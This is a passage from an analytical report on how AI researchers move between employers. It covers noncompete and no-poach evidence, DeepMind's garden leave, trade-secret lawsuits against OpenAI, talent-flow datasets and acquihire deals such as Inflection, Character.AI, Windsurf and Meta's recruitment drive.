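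Some of the inventors who could not change employers within Michigan left the state. A follow-up study by Fleming, Marx, Jasjit Singh and Deborah Strumsky, described by CBS News, found that the most productive and most collaborative inventors were the most likely to leave. Contracts meant to keep the best people from joining competitors had given them a reason to move where the contracts did not apply. Marx told Michigan Public (*Non-compete clauses contribute to Michigan brain drain, study says*, 2015) that highly talented workers were twice as likely to leave Michigan as similar workers were to leave the comparison states. Few people move between states in a given year, so even a doubled rate may not mean many departures.

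*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals who stayed in Michigan became more likely to switch industries after 1985, and that those who switched earned less. The lower pay suggests that their old skills were less useful in their new jobs.

In July 2015, Hawaii instead banned noncompetes, but only for technology workers. The aim was to stimulate the state's economy, according to Fortune (2015). The ban also covers nonsolicit clauses (McDonald Hopkins, *Hawaii bans noncompetes for tech employees*), which can stop former employees from recruiting their old colleagues.

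*Locked In?*, by Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, found that Hawaii's ban on noncompetes raised mobility among technology workers by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Contracts signed before July 2015 stayed in force, so the full effect may be larger. Hawaii's technology industry is small and far from any other, so the results may not apply to San Francisco. Still, mobility changed by similar amounts in opposite directions when one state made noncompetes enforceable and another banned them.

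Balasubramanian and colleagues also compared technology workers across states. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement of noncompetes, workers had held about 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state that did not enforce them. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the ban, because states differ in many ways besides their employment law.

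*The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes lowered earnings and mobility both within the state and across its borders. Stricter enforcement also stopped workers from using a tight labour market to get a raise. AI researchers are in a very tight labour market now, so a noncompete could hold down their pay more than it does for most workers.

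### What happens to invention

In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023) used every change in state noncompete law between 1991 and 2014 to test whether stricter enforcement leads employers to invent more, which might justify lower pay for engineers. An average-sized move towards stricter enforcement instead reduced a state's patents by 16–19% over the following ten years, with patents weighted by how often later inventors cited them.

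Johnson and colleagues concluded that the fall in patents reflected a real loss of invention. They checked whether companies that could hold on to their staff were keeping more inventions secret, which would reduce patents without reducing invention. In the current version of the paper, they report that companies spent more on research and development when enforcement became stricter. But inventors changed jobs less and founded fewer companies, and knowledge spread more slowly, which outweighed the extra spending. The inventing had not just moved to another state either. Estimates that allow for effects across state lines suggest that the national loss is, if anything, larger.

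*Innovation through Labor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2024) estimates the fall in patenting at 13%, mainly among established companies rather than new ones. It also relies on changes in state law, so the two studies are not fully independent. The result still counts against employers' case for noncompetes, which are supposed to help established companies.

### When employers agree not to recruit

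Workers at least see a noncompete when they sign it, but in the 2000s Apple, Google and several other technology companies secretly agreed not to recruit one another's staff. Gibson reproduces emails from 2005 in which Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, complained to Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, about a recruiter who had approached an Apple employee. Schmidt apologised and said the person responsible would be fired within the hour, and Jobs replied with a smiley face.

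The no-poach agreements stopped working when the US Department of Justice began investigating them in 2009. *Employer Market Power in Silicon Valley* (Gibson, 2024) used salaries that employees reported to Glassdoor to compare the colluding companies with others before and after the investigation. The comparison group included Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco, according to IZA World of Labor. The study found that the agreements lowered salaries by 5.6% and also reduced stock bonuses and job satisfaction. The Upjohn Institute's *Tech industry 'no-poach' agreements hurt worker pay and satisfaction* puts the loss at about $28,000 per worker over five years and at least $3.1 billion in all. The companies paid $435 million in damages.

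These workers were well paid, 88% had a degree, and many other companies could use their skills. That weakens Caminade and colleagues' argument about acquihires that AI specialists are safe from monopsony power because they have other offers. If the two American developers agreed not to compete for the six researchers, the foreign firm would be the only bidder left.

Two frontier developers would probably break American competition law if they agreed not to poach each other's staff, even if safety was their only motive. Such an agreement could be a way to calm a race, because poaching can cause hostility between developers.

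### The case for holding people by contract

Employers defend noncompetes by arguing that nobody will invest in something that departing employees can take with them. Suppose training an engineer costs 5 and makes her worth an extra 4 a year to her employer. If she stays two years, the employer gains 3. If a competitor hires her after one year, the employer loses 1, so it won't train her if it expects this. The same reasoning applies to secrets, since a company that fears departures may tell each researcher only what they need to know, which slows everyone down.

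Starr (2019), in *The Use, Abuse, and Enforceability of Non-Compete and No-Poach Agreements*, reviews the evidence on both sides. In Starr's own research, going from no enforcement of noncompetes to average enforcement was associated with 14% more training but lower wages. Workers told about a noncompete before accepting a job tend to earn more and get more training than workers without one, while those told later get no such benefit. Some of that difference may reflect who gets told early, but it suggests that workers with bargaining power can get better terms in exchange for giving up their freedom to leave, and sought-after AI researchers have a lot of bargaining power.

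The rise in research spending that Johnson and colleagues found is probably the best evidence for the employers' case, even though patents fell. Balan (2021), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission writing in a personal capacity, weighed the efficiency arguments for noncompetes and concluded that banning them would be unlikely to do major economic damage. Balan adds that the usual studies leave out some harms, such as making it harder to leave an abusive employer.

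Applying these findings to a few hundred AI researchers involves some guesswork. In Michigan, specialists in narrow fields reacted most strongly, and people who train frontier models are among the most specialised engineers. But their next employer can afford to fight the contract in court or pay them until it expires, which few companies would do for an ordinary engineer. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in AI, where much of the important know-how is never patented.

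The studies are even less informative about security. They measure the losses when an engineer can't move from one law-abiding company to another, and they count the spread of knowledge as a benefit, but it is harmful if the knowledge spreads to a hostile state. A noncompete is a weak defence because it expires after a year or so and a foreign government has little reason to respect it. It could even backfire, because if the six had signed noncompetes that American courts would enforce, the foreign firm might be the only bidder they could join straight away. Governments have stronger tools, including controls on what researchers may share abroad.

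### California, Britain and John Jumper

Most American frontier developers are in California, which has refused to enforce noncompetes against employees since 1872. The state makes an exception for people who sell a business. A developer that bought the six researchers' company could require the shareholders who sold to it not to compete, but not people it simply hired. This gives a buyer worried about a rival another reason to prefer an acquihire.

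In the rest of the United States, noncompete law still varies by state. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule banning nearly all noncompetes, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that August, as Ezel's *Employee Non-Compete Agreement and Enforceability Memo* records. The commission abandoned its appeal in September 2025, which left the matter to the states.

British courts will enforce a noncompete that goes no further than the employer's legitimate interests require, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London, uses such clauses. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes terms that keep staff from joining competitors for months after they resign, especially people who worked on the Gemini models. Some senior researchers spend a full year on garden leave, paid but not working. Google calls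 its terms standard. Critics say they may push researchers abroad, much as noncompetes pushed workers out of Michigan.

In *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, Nolan (2025) describes Anthropic's rivals, including DeepMind, rushing to keep researchers by offering very high pay and imposing strict noncompetes.

The best-known case is John Jumper's. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and announced in June 2026 that he was leaving DeepMind for Anthropic. According to Outlook Business' *Google Set to Lose Two More Researchers to Anthropic*, which cites a Bloomberg report, he will probably not start until 2027 because of British noncompetes. Jumper gave a different reason for the gap, writing in a statement reproduced in Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* that he would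 join "after taking some time to recharge". Both may be true, and the terms of his contract are not public.

The restrictions did not stop people from resigning. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with Jumper, followed him towards Anthropic within days, and Fortune (2026) lists several other departures. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, left for OpenAI the same month. *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* (Love, Mascarenhas and Metz) reports that Google had taken computing power away from one of his projects shortly before he left. A noncompete can delay a researcher's next job, but it doesn't resolve a grievance like that.

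A year is a long delay in AI. If Buck and Anders' guess that inside access is worth 2.5 months is roughly right, a researcher who has spent a year at home knows little about current projects that a competitor could still use. The skill of training large models lasts longer, so the delay protects DeepMind's plans much better than its know-how. DeepMind pays the researcher's salary during that year, but neither it nor anyone else gets any work from them.

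The effect on safety depends on where the person is going. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, the risk of disaster was 60% before anyone moved. Suppose people worth 0.1 resign, and garden leave keeps them out of both teams for a year:

| Who resigns | Risk if they start at once | Risk during garden leave |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's staff, to join the runner-up | 100% | 80% |
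| Runner-up's staff, to join the leader | 20% | 40% |

Garden leave makes the race safer when people are leaving the front-runner but more dangerous when they are joining it, and employers enforce the contract in both cases.

In 2023 the British government announced a three-month cap on noncompetes, which would not have applied to paid garden leave. The cap never became law. In November 2025 the next government sought views on options ranging from a limit on length to a ban. If a new reform also exempted garden leave, it would change little for DeepMind's senior staff, because the company could still keep them at home on full pay.

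### Suing over secrets instead

California employers can't forbid employees to change jobs, but federal law lets them seek damages if someone wrongfully acquires, discloses or uses their trade secrets. Two recent suits against OpenAI show how much protection this gives them.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in September 2025. It alleged that eight employees had taken source code for its chatbot, Grok, and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it alleged nothing about what OpenAI itself had done, as Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft* reports.

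xAI tried again with a narrower claim. It said that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had revealed its training methods in a presentation to OpenAI's recruiters. Lin dismissed this version for good on 15 June. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) sets out her reasoning. Continued interest in Li would count as encouraging theft only if OpenAI knew, or had reason to know, that he was giving away secrets, and xAI had not ruled out innocent explanations. Even if Li did reveal secrets, a company does not "acquire" them in the legal sense merely by listening to what a candidate volunteers.

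The ruling gives employers a lot of freedom in hiring, since almost any interview with an experienced researcher touches on past work. xAI has given notice that it will appeal, according to Blumberg's *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, and OpenAI has asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million towards its legal costs. xAI is also suing Li, who denies wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. So even when the case against the new employer is weak, the researcher may still face a lawsuit, which could make colleagues hesitate to leave.

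Apple's suit, filed on 10 July 2026, concerns consumer devices rather than AI models, but its allegations go much further than xAI's. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, a former engineer, kept a company laptop, used a software flaw to reach Apple's shared folders after leaving, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. It also says that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios. An article on Mondaq contrasts these claims of deliberate acquisition with xAI's claim that OpenAI sat through a presentation.

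In October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over interview guides, scripts and presentations that might mention Apple's technology. He refused to give Apple early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, but said Apple could make narrower requests. The two sides' forensic experts disagree about whether Liu used a file containing trade secrets, as Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports.

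At a hearing on 14 October, Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed information while the case continues and agreed to have 14 employees' devices copied for examination. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*, this gave Apple most of what it wanted, and the judge can enforce the promise.

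None of this returns any employees to Apple. About 400 of its former employees work at OpenAI, and Apple's lawyer told the court that only a few of them had done anything wrong. A trade-secret suit can recover files and stop a company from using them, but the engineers keep their experience and their new jobs. Such a suit protects explicit knowledge far better than tacit knowledge. A developer that mainly wants to keep its people from joining a rival gains little from it beyond any fear and delay it causes.

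OpenAI says Apple's lawsuit is meant to cause such fear. On 27 November it filed counterclaims accusing Apple of setting up departing employees for accusations of theft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets* (2026). OpenAI also alleges that an engineer who spent six months there before returning to Apple sent confidential documents to personal accounts, including a 76-page file on an unreleased component. Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026) reports 12 counterclaims, eight of them from Liu and Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, who also used to work at Apple. Apple denies obtaining OpenAI's secrets through the engineer.

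The counterclaims also challenge a contract term that bars former Apple employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. Hawaii banned this kind of clause along with noncompetes. It matters most when a group wants to move together, as the six researchers might. *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026) gives the trial date as 19 July 2027. So far neither company has proved in court that the other stole anything.

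## Data on where AI researchers go

Court cases cover only the few job moves that end in a dispute. Economists study the rest using the career histories people post on professional networking sites. Revelio Labs, a data company, collects these histories, and two recent studies use them to track AI staff as they move between employers.

### Mapping job moves

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, by Donghang Li, Yunhan Zheng and colleagues, uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. The researchers classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms, such as "deep learning", "PyTorch" and "chatbot". They counted an AI move whenever someone left an AI-related job for a different company, even if the new job wasn't AI-related. They then built a network for each year from 2010 to 2022,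 with companies as points and job moves as arrows between them.

The study measures a different group from the few hundred people who can build frontier systems. Its search terms include "logistic regression" and "virtual reality", so a bank's credit analyst could count as AI talent. It covers only publicly listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and it treats DeepMind as part of its parent, Alphabet. It covers the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia but excludes moves between them.

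### How concentrated AI hiring is

A Gini coefficient measures how unequally something is shared. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one party has nearly everything. Suppose ten companies hire 100 AI specialists between them. If each company hires ten, the coefficient is 0. If one hires 73 and the others hire three each, it is 0.63.

Li and colleagues found that, among companies that received any AI moves, the coefficient of concentration rose from 0.602 in 2010 to 0.785 in 2022. Over the same period, the share of moves that went to the top tenth of these companies rose from 55.8% to 73.0%. AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring, where the coefficient stayed near 0.885 and the top tenth received about 83% of moves.

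Part of the increase may come from how few AI hires there were in the early years. The calculation leaves out companies with no AI hires, and when hires are rare, most of the remaining companies have made only one or two, so they look equal. In Southeast Asia in 2010, only eight companies made any AI hires, and each made the same number. As AI jobs became more common, the measured gap between large and small employers would have grown even if the large ones had been no more dominant than before.

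The study also tested for preferential attachment, a pattern in which the companies that have already hired the most people attract the most new hires. An exponent describes its strength. If the exponent is 1, a company with ten times as many past AI hires as another will attract ten times as many new ones. In the United States the estimate was 1.046, or about 11 times as many. For other jobs it was 0.965, or about nine times. The pattern was much stronger in Southeast Asia, with an exponent of 1.239, or about 17 times.

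The American advantage is small, but it can build up over the years. It doesn't prove that hiring people makes it easier to hire more, because a company may attract researchers every year for the same reason, such as high pay or plentiful computing power.

### Whether the leaders stay ahead

Li and colleagues used PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages, to find the companies at the centre of the network. A company gets a high score if it hires many people from other high-scoring companies. The researchers called the top tenth the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6% of companies in the AI core were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5% for other jobs. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%.

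So outsiders can enter the core, but this is weak evidence that the highest-ranked companies change. The American AI network had 2,255 companies in 2022, so its core had about 225 members, and a few hires could move a company near the cut-off in or out. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple ranked highest that year.

Companies that rose sharply in the network were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that had not. The evidence for higher profits was less conclusive. Investors may have valued the new staff, or good business prospects may have attracted both investors and staff.

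The study stops at 2022 because Revelio's coverage of job moves gets worse after that. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the figures describe the market before the current competition for AI researchers.

### What people bring with them

*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) uses more than 460 million Revelio records to study whether companies benefit from AI work done at the employers they hire from. It follows 3,502 American public companies from 2010 to 2023. These companies had hired AI staff from nearly 16,000 employers.

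The study scored each company by the average share of staff who worked on AI at its new hires' former employers. If a company hired three AI specialists from an employer where 10% of the staff worked on AI, and one from an employer where 2% did, its score would be 8%. The study then checked whether companies with higher scores sold more than their capital, materials and workforce would predict.

Doubling the score was associated with only about 0.35% more sales. Earlier research had found an effect four to six times as large for IT staff in general, but IT staff made up about 2% of the workforce and AI staff only 0.2%. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that, relative to their numbers, AI hires spread two to three times as much productivity as IT hires. This comparison is rough because it combines estimates from different studies and periods. When Wang and colleagues also accounted for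 hires of other IT staff, the AI effect fell by more than half.

Companies gained from hiring people whose former employers had flat hierarchies or regularly tested prototypes and ran experiments. Once the researchers allowed for these traits, the former employer's share of AI staff made no measurable difference. They suggest that people at companies with these traits do more varied work and learn how to make a model useful in practice. However, they measured flatness by dividing the number of employees by the number of levels in the hierarchy, which could not exceed 12, so a very large company could count as flat just because of its size.

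Another possibility is that successful companies attract people from better employers. To check, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce noncompetes, which affect whom a company can hire but should not directly affect its sales. The results pointed in the same direction.

Developers can learn what their rivals know by hiring their researchers, but the colleagues who stay behind still know much of what the departing researcher knew. That retained knowledge weakens one result from the racing model, because the earlier extension assumed that the old team lost everything the new team gained. If the old team loses only half as much, and the leader hires people worth 0.10 from the runner-up, the runner-up falls to 0.65 rather than 0.60, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 30% rather than to 20%.

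Moves in both directions can also narrow a lead. If two developers each lose ten researchers to the other, neither has grown, but both know more about the other's methods, and the one that was behind probably had more to learn. The value of denying researchers to a rival fades for a similar reason. If the frontier developer hires the six researchers, it keeps their method from the foreign firm only until someone who has learned it leaves for that firm.

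### Arrivals and departures since 2023

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that sells data on the job market. Zeki analyzed 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, comparing how many joined each company with how many left.

| Company | Period | Arrivals per departure | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
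|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | not given |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2 | 27% |

DeepMind's figure is for a later period than the others, so the ranking is only approximate. The decline in DeepMind's ratio is clearer, since it had about 12 arrivals per departure in the second quarter of 2023.

The ratio of arrivals to departures depends heavily on growth. A company that stays the same size has one arrival per departure, even if its staff are content. But growth does not explain the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If each grew at its average rate in 2025, then for every 100 researchers and engineers at the start of the year, Anthropic hired about 159 and lost 7, and OpenAI hired about 118 and lost 21. Data from the investment firm SignalFire, cited by The Pragmatic Engineer, also put Anthropic's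 staff retention above that of the other AI labs. OpenAI kept 67% of its employees for at least two years, about the same as large technology companies.

DeepMind's staff losses have helped its closest competitors. Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but its share fell to 18.6% in 2025–26. That fall is better evidence that a leader can lose its position than the turnover among 225 core companies.

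If two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, it gained about 31 specialists in language or multimodal models for every 19 it lost. Zeki describes a net loss of language-model expertise because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. That difference may have lowered their share of the staff, but it doesn't mean their number fell. The figures don't measure whether the newcomers were as good as the people who left.

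Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, made a similar point about size in June, saying in Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent* that DeepMind had by far the largest and broadest group of researchers of any lab. That is compatible with Zeki's figures, because a large lab can stay ahead in size for years while a smaller one catches up.

Some researchers may have left DeepMind because it made publishing harder. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers to keep competitors from using the research. Nolan quotes a former engineer who says that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and then had to build products for Google. Zeki's analysts think the publishing rules made DeepMind less appealing. If they are right, rules meant to protect DeepMind's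 knowledge have encouraged people to leave and take it with them. The timing fits this explanation, but rivals were also offering very high pay.

Fortune (2025) reports a SignalFire finding that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) excludes Meta's AI division from its frontier lab figures because LinkedIn does not list it separately from the rest of Meta. Any comparison that includes Meta therefore depends on how the analyst identifies its AI staff.

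Most hiring probably has little to do with weakening the closest rival. The Pragmatic Engineer's list of Anthropic's main sources of recruits starts with Google (often DeepMind), Meta, the payments company Stripe and Microsoft. OpenAI's list starts with Google, Meta and Apple. Neither company appears on the other's list.

### Moves that reach the news

Another approach is to count the moves that journalists report. Keenable, an automated research service, used AI to compile several such lists, with inconsistent results. *The AI talent war* (2026) lists 46 moves between eight labs since January 2025, 19 of them to Meta. A day later, in answer to the same question, *Google DeepMind is the biggest donor in the frontier talent shuffle* (2026) listed 36 moves, half of them from DeepMind and only seven to Meta. Meta received 24 of the 41 moves in *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026),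 while OpenAI was the top destination in *Frontier AI talent movement* (2026), with ten of 25.

The lists differ partly because they cover different labs. The list of 36 includes Microsoft AI, which hired six people from DeepMind, while the list of 46 leaves it out. But both include Meta, so the difference between 19 arrivals there in one list and seven in the other must come mainly from which reports the searches found and which moves passed checking.

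All four lists also miss people who change jobs quietly. Reporters are more likely to notice a famous scientist or a group leaving together, and the list of 46 includes 13 people who joined Meta in June 2025. The lists can show that researchers move between two labs, but not how many do. In the list of 36, OpenAI lost nine researchers and gained seven, which fits the idea that know-how travels in both directions.

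### From universities to companies

Developers also recruit from universities, which doesn't directly take researchers from a competitor. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) covers 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. It links their publications to US Census Bureau employment records, so it includes data on people after they stopped publishing.

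Industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and early 2020s. Pay is an obvious reason. Adjusted for inflation, earnings at the 99th percentile rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry between 2001 and 2021, and from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities. The true gap is probably wider, because the records leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains.

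Young researchers increasingly moved to companies at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of such moves among academics under 40 rose from 2.6% to 3.8% after 2017, the year Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Moves to newer or smaller companies did not increase. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the rise may reflect a change in how the study classified Google.

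Akcigit and colleagues measured how the move affected research by comparing people who left for industry with people who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry were publishing 64% fewer papers a year than expected based on the comparison group. They had 530% more patents, but from a low base, and their chance of patenting anything in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

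When a developer hires a professor, the professor publishes much less. This has some of the effect of constraint on rivals, because they lose papers that any company could have read, as do students and other scientists.

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) describes a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers, which found that their published work became less novel and less cited as they spent more time in industry. Companies may be keeping the most original work secret, which could explain the decline.

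New graduates may now be moving away from industry. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new PhDs took jobs in academia rather than industry. Akcigit and colleagues' data end in 2021, so the two findings are compatible. Companies may have become less interested in beginners. SignalFire found that large technology companies were hiring about 65% fewer people at entry level than in 2019, although that figure covers all kinds of jobs. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

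A developer can also hire a professor part-time. Fortune (2025) reports that before ChatGPT, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta often let established academics keep their university posts so that these academics could continue to train students. Professors disagree about whether these arrangements have become rarer. If they have, developers are hiring away some of the professors who would have trained their future staff.

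## Deals that took whole teams, and whether the people stayed

Developers recruit most professors and engineers one at a time, but they have spent some of the largest sums in AI on whole teams. The buyer pays up front for work that will take years, so much of the deal's value depends on how long the staff stay. While they stay, the buyer gets their work and keeps them away from a rival.

### Acquired staff and direct hires

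Every employer loses some new hires, so the turnover of an acquired team means little without a comparison. The management scholar Daniel Kim made that comparison in *Predictable Exodus* (2019), using US Census Bureau records that link workers to employers. He studied about 3,700 young high-tech companies that other firms bought between 1990 and 2011, and compared 230,000 of their employees with 1.6 million people the same buyers hired directly.

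Kim matched each acquired worker with someone of the same gender and similar age and earnings whom the buyer hired directly in the same year the worker joined. Both worked for the same company, so a generally unpleasant employer could not explain a difference between them.

Within a year, 34% of the acquired workers had left, compared with 12% of the direct hires. The gap then narrowed, probably because the people who disliked their new employer had already gone. Acquisition raised turnover most among the best-paid quarter of staff, though this difference took two years to appear. Kim suspects these employees were waiting for a large part of their shares to vest, so that they could keep them after leaving.

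Direct hires choose their employer, while most startup employees have no say in who buys their company. Kim tested whether this explains the gap by looking at where people went when they left each startup before the sale. If most had moved to other young companies, the startup had probably attracted people who prefer working at young companies. Workers from the quarter of startups where this pattern was strongest were about 12 percentage points more likely to leave the buyer within three years than workers from the quarter where it was weakest. The same measure, applied to direct hires' previous employers, did not predict which direct hires would leave.

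One of Kim's examples is Yahoo's 2005 purchase of Dialpad, an internet-calling company with 40 employees. Yahoo wanted the team to build its own calling software, and almost all of them joined. More than 70% left within three years, mainly because they disliked the bureaucracy of a large company, and Yahoo eventually closed the business.

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, used more than 30 million résumés to study acquisitions of venture-backed startups over two decades. They also found much higher turnover among acquired staff than among matched direct hires. Unlike Kim's records, the résumés show job titles and education. The gap was larger for senior staff and people with advanced degrees, and departures were most common in important executive, technical and sales roles. In Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology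 Sector?*, Stuart gives much the same explanation as Kim, that people who chose a small company may be a poor match for a large one.

Buyers can do something to narrow this gap. In a later paper, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim found that it was smaller among people who had worked at the startup longer, in teams whose founders stayed, and where the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. Noncompete contracts seem to help less, since the gap in the 2019 draft was about the same in states that enforced them strictly as in states that did not.

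Both studies cover more than acquihires. Companies also buy startups for their patents or customers, or to remove a competitor, and may then try less hard to keep the staff than buyers that mainly want the people. Kim's records don't distinguish people who resigned from people the buyer dismissed, although those who left acquired jobs were not noticeably more likely to become unemployed. Kim also cites an earlier sample of roughly 100 acquihires from 2009 to 2013, in which about 90% of the engineers stayed for at least a year.

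Turnover on the scale Kim found would raise the break-even point for the six researchers. The frontier developer broke even at a 30% chance that they would otherwise join the foreign firm, assuming that all six stayed. It would break even at 38% if they left at the rate of Kim's direct hires, and at 61% if they left at the rate of the acquired workers. Both figures are based on the assumption that anyone who leaves in the first year contributes nothing and is then as likely to join the foreign firm as before.

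The lower figure probably fits the six better, because they can choose among three offers. Reverse acquihires also give people more choice than ordinary acquisitions, since each person decides whether to accept a job with the buyer.

### Five deals since 2024

The best-known AI deals are too recent and too few for a matched comparison, so they are more useful as case histories. The prices below come mostly from press reports. They combine licence fees, payments to investors and sometimes staff pay, so they are not directly comparable.

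| Deal | Date | Price | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | about $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of the staff | A smaller company selling AI to businesses |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | about $330 million | David Luan and most of the staff | A much smaller company with a licence fee |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | about $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 researchers | The chatbot service and most of the staff |
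| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% | Alexandr Wang and several colleagues | The data business, under a new chief executive |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | about $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 others | The product and more than 200 staff |

Inflection had built its own large models and a consumer chatbot, Pi. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products, and in August 2025 it began publicly testing a large language model it had trained itself. It is hard to say how much the Inflection team contributed, because the test began 17 months after the deal and Microsoft had plenty of other engineers and computing power. The deal's effect on Inflection is clearer. Inflection stopped trying to build frontier models and turned to business customers, though it had already been struggling to make money from its chatbot.

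Adept was developing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in ordinary software. Luan, who had led Adept, set up and led a laboratory for Amazon in San Francisco. The laboratory released an agent for web browsers in March 2025. Luan left Amazon in early 2026, about 20 months after joining.

Shazeer's case is the most revealing because he went on to join one of Google's main rivals. He co-invented the transformer and left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI with De Freitas. Google brought them both back in 2024 and made Shazeer a co-leader of Gemini, its main family of models. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI, the same week John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

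Google kept Shazeer for about 22 months after the deal. He worked on Gemini while its models improved greatly, although many other people worked on them too. The deal also delayed his move to OpenAI, but by the time he went there he knew far more about Gemini than he had at Character.AI, which may have made him more valuable to OpenAI.

Character.AI kept its users but stopped trying to train its own frontier models and relied more on other companies' models. Google could have made that loss to the wider market temporary only by letting the researchers return to a startup, which it had no reason to do.

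OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, which made a coding tool, for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through. Google hired Windsurf's founders and some of its engineers almost immediately. Three days after Google's deal, another AI coding company, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, including the product and most of the staff, so the competitor stayed on the market. In November 2025, Google released Antigravity, a coding tool that the former Windsurf team had helped to build. OpenAI had missed the acquisition but already had its own coding agent.

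Nvidia used a similar structure to hire the leaders of the chip designer Groq in December 2025. Meta also brought in Scale AI's chief executive by buying a stake in the company rather than acquiring it outright, and that deal was the start of a much larger hiring campaign.

### Meta's recruitment drive

Meta had fallen behind by early 2025. Critics accused it of training its Llama 4 model on the answers to benchmark tests, which a Meta executive denied. In June it bought 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its first chief AI officer. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Fortune (2026). Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, moved work elsewhere once a competitor owned nearly half of the company.

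Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then recruited researchers from rival labs for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune describes pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares. According to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*, OpenAI's Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million and larger pay packages. Altman was trying to keep those employees, so he was not a neutral source.

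The most famous offer went to Andrew Tulloch, who had spent 11 years at Meta before moving to OpenAI and then co-founding Thinking Machines Lab. According to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's package could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years if every bonus and share paid out in full. Meta's spokesman called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch refused at first, then joined some months later for an undisclosed sum. Many later reports treat the $1.5 billion as his actual pay.

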